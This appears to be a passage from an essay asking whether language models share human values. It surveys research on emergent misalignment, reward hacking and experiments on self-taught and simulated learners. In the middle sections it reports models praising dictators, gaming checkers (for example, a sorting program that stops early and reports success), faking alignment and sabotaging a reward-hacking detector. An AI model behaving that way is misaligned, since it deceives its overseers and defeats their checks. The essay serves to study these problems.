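The models could evidently write better when a prompt urged them to, but the prospect of an outcome they had ranked high made no detectable difference to their writing. The prospect of a harmful outcome made it worse. Zhou and Ackerman had picked harms that developers probably train models to avoid, so the values that most clearly affected behaviour may be ones that people deliberately taught. Zhou and Ackerman did not give people the same test, and a professional translator, for example, might also do equally good work for any sponsor.

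These results are better evidence that language models share human concepts than that they share human values. The most stable part of the ranking puts saving a life above receiving money, and receiving money above going into debt, an order that a model would learn from nearly any human text. The surprising exchange rates are the least stable part, and nobody has shown that a model will work to bring about the outcomes it picks when asked.

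### When a narrow lesson spreads

A model's values can also change in ways that its trainers did not plan. Jan Betley and colleagues reported such a case in 2025 and published it in *Nature* in 2026 as *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of programming requests answered with insecure code and no warning to the user. When asked questions unrelated to programming, the resulting model sometimes praised dictators, recommended crimes or said that humanity should be wiped out. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

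The rate of bad answers depends a good deal on the questions. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, notes that Betley and colleagues found bad answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% on a broader set of 48. When they presented the same code as material for a security course, the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared. The model therefore seems to have responded to what the code implied about its author rather than to the code itself.

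One hopeful reading is that the model had learned a single direction of good and bad. A direction is a fixed pattern of changes to the numbers a network uses to represent an input. If honesty, kindness and secure code all lie towards the same end of this direction, training the model away from secure code will also push it away from honesty and kindness. Yudkowsky, who generally expects machine values to be alien, wrote in 2025 that the result was possibly good news for this reason. If all good things are linked inside the model, pushing it towards some of them might also push it towards the rest, which would make human values less fragile than he had feared.

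Anna Soligo and colleagues provided some support for this reading in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They trained copies of a model on different kinds of bad advice and extracted the direction that separated each copy's bad answers from its good ones. The directions were very similar, mostly above 0.8 on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that the agreement depends on the training examples. In the model Olmo, the directions from bad medical and bad financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, while those from bad medical advice and insecure code were practically unrelated, with a similarity of −0.04. Li and colleagues then removed each of these two directions from the copy that had learned from bad medical advice.

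| Direction removed from the medical copy | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | 4.48% |
| Its own direction | 1.30% |
| The direction from insecure code | 15.28% |

Removing the wrong direction more than tripled the rate, whereas removing either one should have lowered it if both represented badness in general. Li and colleagues also found that a question was more likely to get a bad answer the closer the original model's representation of it was to those of the training examples. They see the effect as ordinary generalisation from those examples. This pattern did not appear consistently when they told models to act evil, so training on bad examples does more than activate a general evil character. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, likewise found that a network's activity before the narrow training predicted how well it would behave afterwards.

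Nadaf's evidence suggests the opposite. He gave a model with 14 billion parameters (adjustable weights) the same passage twice, once with an instruction saying the speaker was dangerously reckless and once with one saying the speaker was careful. The difference in the network's activity showed how it represented the kind of person speaking. He repeated this for four unrelated subjects, including code, and the patterns overlapped 657 times as much as random ones would.

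Nadaf then blocked the shared pattern while training the model on bad examples, and the rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Blocking a random pattern of the same size had no effect. When he added the shared pattern to the model without this training, up to 45.4% of its answers became misaligned. This is strong evidence that the pattern matters in that model, but blocking it also prevented the model from learning the narrow lesson. Recklessness is also only one way to be bad, so the pattern may not represent good and bad in general.

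The two sets of results may be compatible, because a model could have a shared representation of reckless speakers and still change in quite different ways when it learns from different examples. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight models on 13 sets of harmful examples and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour separately, including deception, discrimination and flattery. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misbehaviour could misbehave in very different ways. If models varied only along a single scale from good to bad, one would expect the eight kinds to rise and fall together more closely.

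Some of the evidence may also be fragile. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a difference in answer length largely explained why a few good examples seemed to cure the misbehaviour almost at once. Nadaf could not reproduce the original contrast in his model's answers. Models trained on the security-course version misbehaved at least as often as those trained on the plain insecure code.

### Where the moral representations come from

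Even if researchers found a single direction of good and bad, it would not have come from mathematics alone. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) traced the relevant patterns back towards their source using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activity into many simpler features, each active only some of the time. Training on harmful examples strengthened features connected with sarcasm, deception and manipulation. When the researchers strengthened individual features directly, up to 62% of a previously well-behaved model's answers became misaligned.

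They then searched a million web documents for text that activated those features and repeatedly found stories about villains, domination and harmful power. This does not prove that these documents taught the model the features, but it suggests that the model has learned what kind of character does such things in the stories people write.

Anders Woodruff reported in *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that a model could begin to misbehave after training on harmless but unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. There is no logical connection between liking bad music and behaving badly. The most likely explanation is that odd tastes are associated with odd or unpleasant characters in human writing, and the model learned the association. If so, its concepts of beauty and goodness are connected partly because ours are, at least in fiction.

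### Rewards that a program can check

Training on mathematics and code comes closest to giving a language model a formal goal. The reward can be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, with no person judging whether the answer is kind or tasteful.

The Chinese company DeepSeek tested this in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). One of its models, R1-Zero, skipped the feedback stage and went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning on checkable problems. Its accuracy on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. It learned to write long chains of reasoning and check its own work, but it also began to mix languages while reasoning. The formal reward had given it no reason to stay readable, so for a later model DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly lowered performance. This finding concerns the readability of the model's reasoning,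 not its values.

An automated checker can only check what somebody thought to test, so a model may find a way to pass without doing the task, which is called reward hacking. For instance, a model asked to write a sorting program could make the program stop early and report success, so the checker records a pass although nothing has been sorted.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published in November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied the effects of reward hacking, in which a model learns to cheat on its training tasks. They gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat, then trained it on real coding tasks that they knew it could cheat on. It learned to cheat, and at about the same point it began to misbehave in other ways. It pretended to share its developers' aims, cooperated with imaginary criminals and reasoned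 about harmful goals. When the researchers asked it to help write a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

The researchers repeated the training with an added instruction saying that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated almost whenever it could, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. The checker gave the same reward in both cases, so this purely formal reward cannot by itself explain the difference. The misbehaviour fell because the instruction changed the meaning of cheating. The model had learned from human writing that people who cheat tend to do other bad things, and the instruction made the cheating look more like a permitted move in a game.

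A program that had never been exposed to the idea of cheating would not associate it with other misbehaviour. AlphaZero would exploit a flaw in its rules as readily as it plays any other strong move, and this would not lead to dishonesty elsewhere. The spread of misbehaviour in language models is therefore evidence that they have learned a concept of cheating with some of its human connections, though here those connections made the model behave worse.

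### Problems that a model sets itself

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks still uses problems that people collected. Andrew Zhao and colleagues did without such problems in *Absolute Zero* (2025). They had one model both invent small programming problems and try to solve them. The model had to predict a program's output, find an input that would give a certain output, or write a program that fit a few examples. A computer ran the code to check the answers.

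The proposer's reward is

r = 1 − s, or 0 if s is 0 or 1

where s is the share of attempts in which the solver succeeds. If the solver succeeds in two attempts out of eight, s is 0.25 and the proposer earns 0.75. It earns nothing for a problem that the solver always or never solves. Like Schmidhuber's formula for interest, this rewards problems that are neither trivial nor hopeless, although it measures difficulty and not learning.

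Trained without any outside problems, the models improved on standard tests of coding and mathematics. The average gain was about 6 points for a 3-billion-parameter model, about 10 for a 7-billion-parameter model and about 13 for a 14-billion-parameter model, so the training helped most when the starting model was already most capable.

The "zero" in the title refers to the problems used in this stage. The starting models had already learned from an enormous amount of human text and code, and even the programming language was designed around human ideas of what is useful. One of the models wrote in its reasoning that the aim was to outsmart intelligent machines and less intelligent humans. Its reward involved neither, and the remark sounds like science fiction, which would have been in the model's pretraining data. *Absolute Zero* therefore shows that a formal reward can greatly develop abilities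 that began with human data, but not which values the same reward would produce in a learner that started from nothing.

### A moral verdict without moral instructions

In 2026 an independent researcher posted an experiment on an online forum as evidence that capable systems may reach moral conclusions by reasoning alone. Five language models each played a company director whose only duty was profit. They had to decide whether to capture an alien species for unpaid labour. No law protected the aliens, and nobody would ever find out. The researcher instructed the models to hold no ethical views and to reason only from subjects such as biology, psychology and game theory.

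The post's table shows a clear verdict against the proposal in 73 of 100 trials, not the 97 that the post reports. One of the five models refused to discuss the scenario in all 20 of its trials. In 22 of the 73, the model objected mainly on practical grounds, such as the risk that the aliens would resist. In the other 51, it treated the aliens' interests as mattering morally. The share of such trials rose from 50% in the smallest model to 80% in another, but with 20 trials for each model, chance could account for much of the difference, as the post acknowledges.

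A larger experiment of the same kind would have the same basic problem, because an instruction to hold no ethical views cannot remove what a model has learned. The models' training data included arguments against slavery and many stories about humans who mistreat aliens, so giving the species an unfamiliar name would hide very little. Developers had also trained all five models with human feedback. One step of the exercise was to work out what follows from overriding the interests of a being that has them, which points fairly clearly to the expected answer.

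In one of the trials with the opposite result, the smallest model recognised that the aliens had preferences and would suffer, but recommended the plan because the aliens' ability to solve problems would make them useful workers. It understood the facts that are supposed to lead to the moral conclusion and used them to plan the exploitation. One answer from a small model proves little, but it is the kind of case Dung has in mind when he distinguishes moral understanding from moral motivation.

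The post proposes repeating the test on models that have only been pretrained. This would help separate the effect of human feedback from that of human text, but it would not separate the effect of the text from that of reasoning, because pretrained models have already learned from the text.

### A learner with no human record

To separate those two, researchers would need a capable learner that had never encountered human language, pictures, games or ratings. They could train it in a simulated world with other learners, scarce resources and the possibility of injury, and give it a formal goal such as gaining information. They would train some learners alone and others in groups whose members needed one another. The main explanations of human-like values predict different results.

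| If moral values come from | Learners raised alone | Learners that need one another |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence itself | Develop them | Develop them |
| Pressures shared with people | Do not develop them | Develop at least some of them |
| The particular history of human beings | Do not develop them | Do not develop them, or develop something unfamiliar |

Evidence from language models cannot distinguish between these three explanations, because under each one a system that had learned from human writing would talk about fairness much as people do.

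The researchers would then test for each grade of recognisability. To test for concept-sharing, people could label recorded events in the simulation as fair or unfair, and the researchers could use a linear probe to look for the same distinction in the learners' networks. The probe would have to work on new kinds of event and, as in the AlphaZero study, do better than the same probe on an untrained network.

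A test of whether a learner shares human values would have to remove the rewards for good behaviour. The learner might meet an injured stranger it could help at a small loss to itself, knowing that the stranger could never return the help and no other learner would find out. If it helped, and kept helping after many such encounters had brought it no benefit, that would be much better evidence of kindness than anything a language model has written. Researchers would still have to rule out a habit left over from situations in which helping was rewarded.

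Designing the world without building in the answer would be difficult. For example, if injured creatures cried out, or if every resource came in pieces that were easy to halve, the designers would have made some human concepts easier to find. Having several teams build worlds independently and state their predictions in advance would reduce this problem but not remove it.

Parts of the experiment have been run. *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker et al., 2019) describes simulated agents that learned to play hide-and-seek without human examples. The hiders learned to build shelters, the seekers learned to climb over the walls with ramps, and the hiders then learned to lock the ramps away first. DeepMind's *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) describes agents trained on a huge variety of games in simulated three-dimensional worlds. These agents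 could make progress in games they had never played. People designed the worlds and set the goals in both studies, and the hiders cooperated because they shared a reward. The agents could do very little outside their games.

Other researchers have tried to replace human text in pretraining. In *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos* (2024), Shiyang Zhang and colleagues trained networks of the kind used in language models to predict rows of cells that change according to simple rules. After some further training on reasoning puzzles and on predicting chess moves, the networks that had first learned from more complex patterns did better at both tasks. A network can therefore learn something useful from data that humans did not produce, although the abilities in this study were modest.

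A cheaper experiment would withhold only part of the human record. Researchers could train a language model from scratch on text that never discusses fairness, then teach it the word from a few examples and test how well it judges new cases. Thorough filtering would be hard, because a story about two sisters and one toy can teach a lot about fairness without naming it. If the model learned quickly, that would suggest the concept can be reconstructed from text about the rest of human life, but it wouldn't show that the concept can be reconstructed from mathematics.
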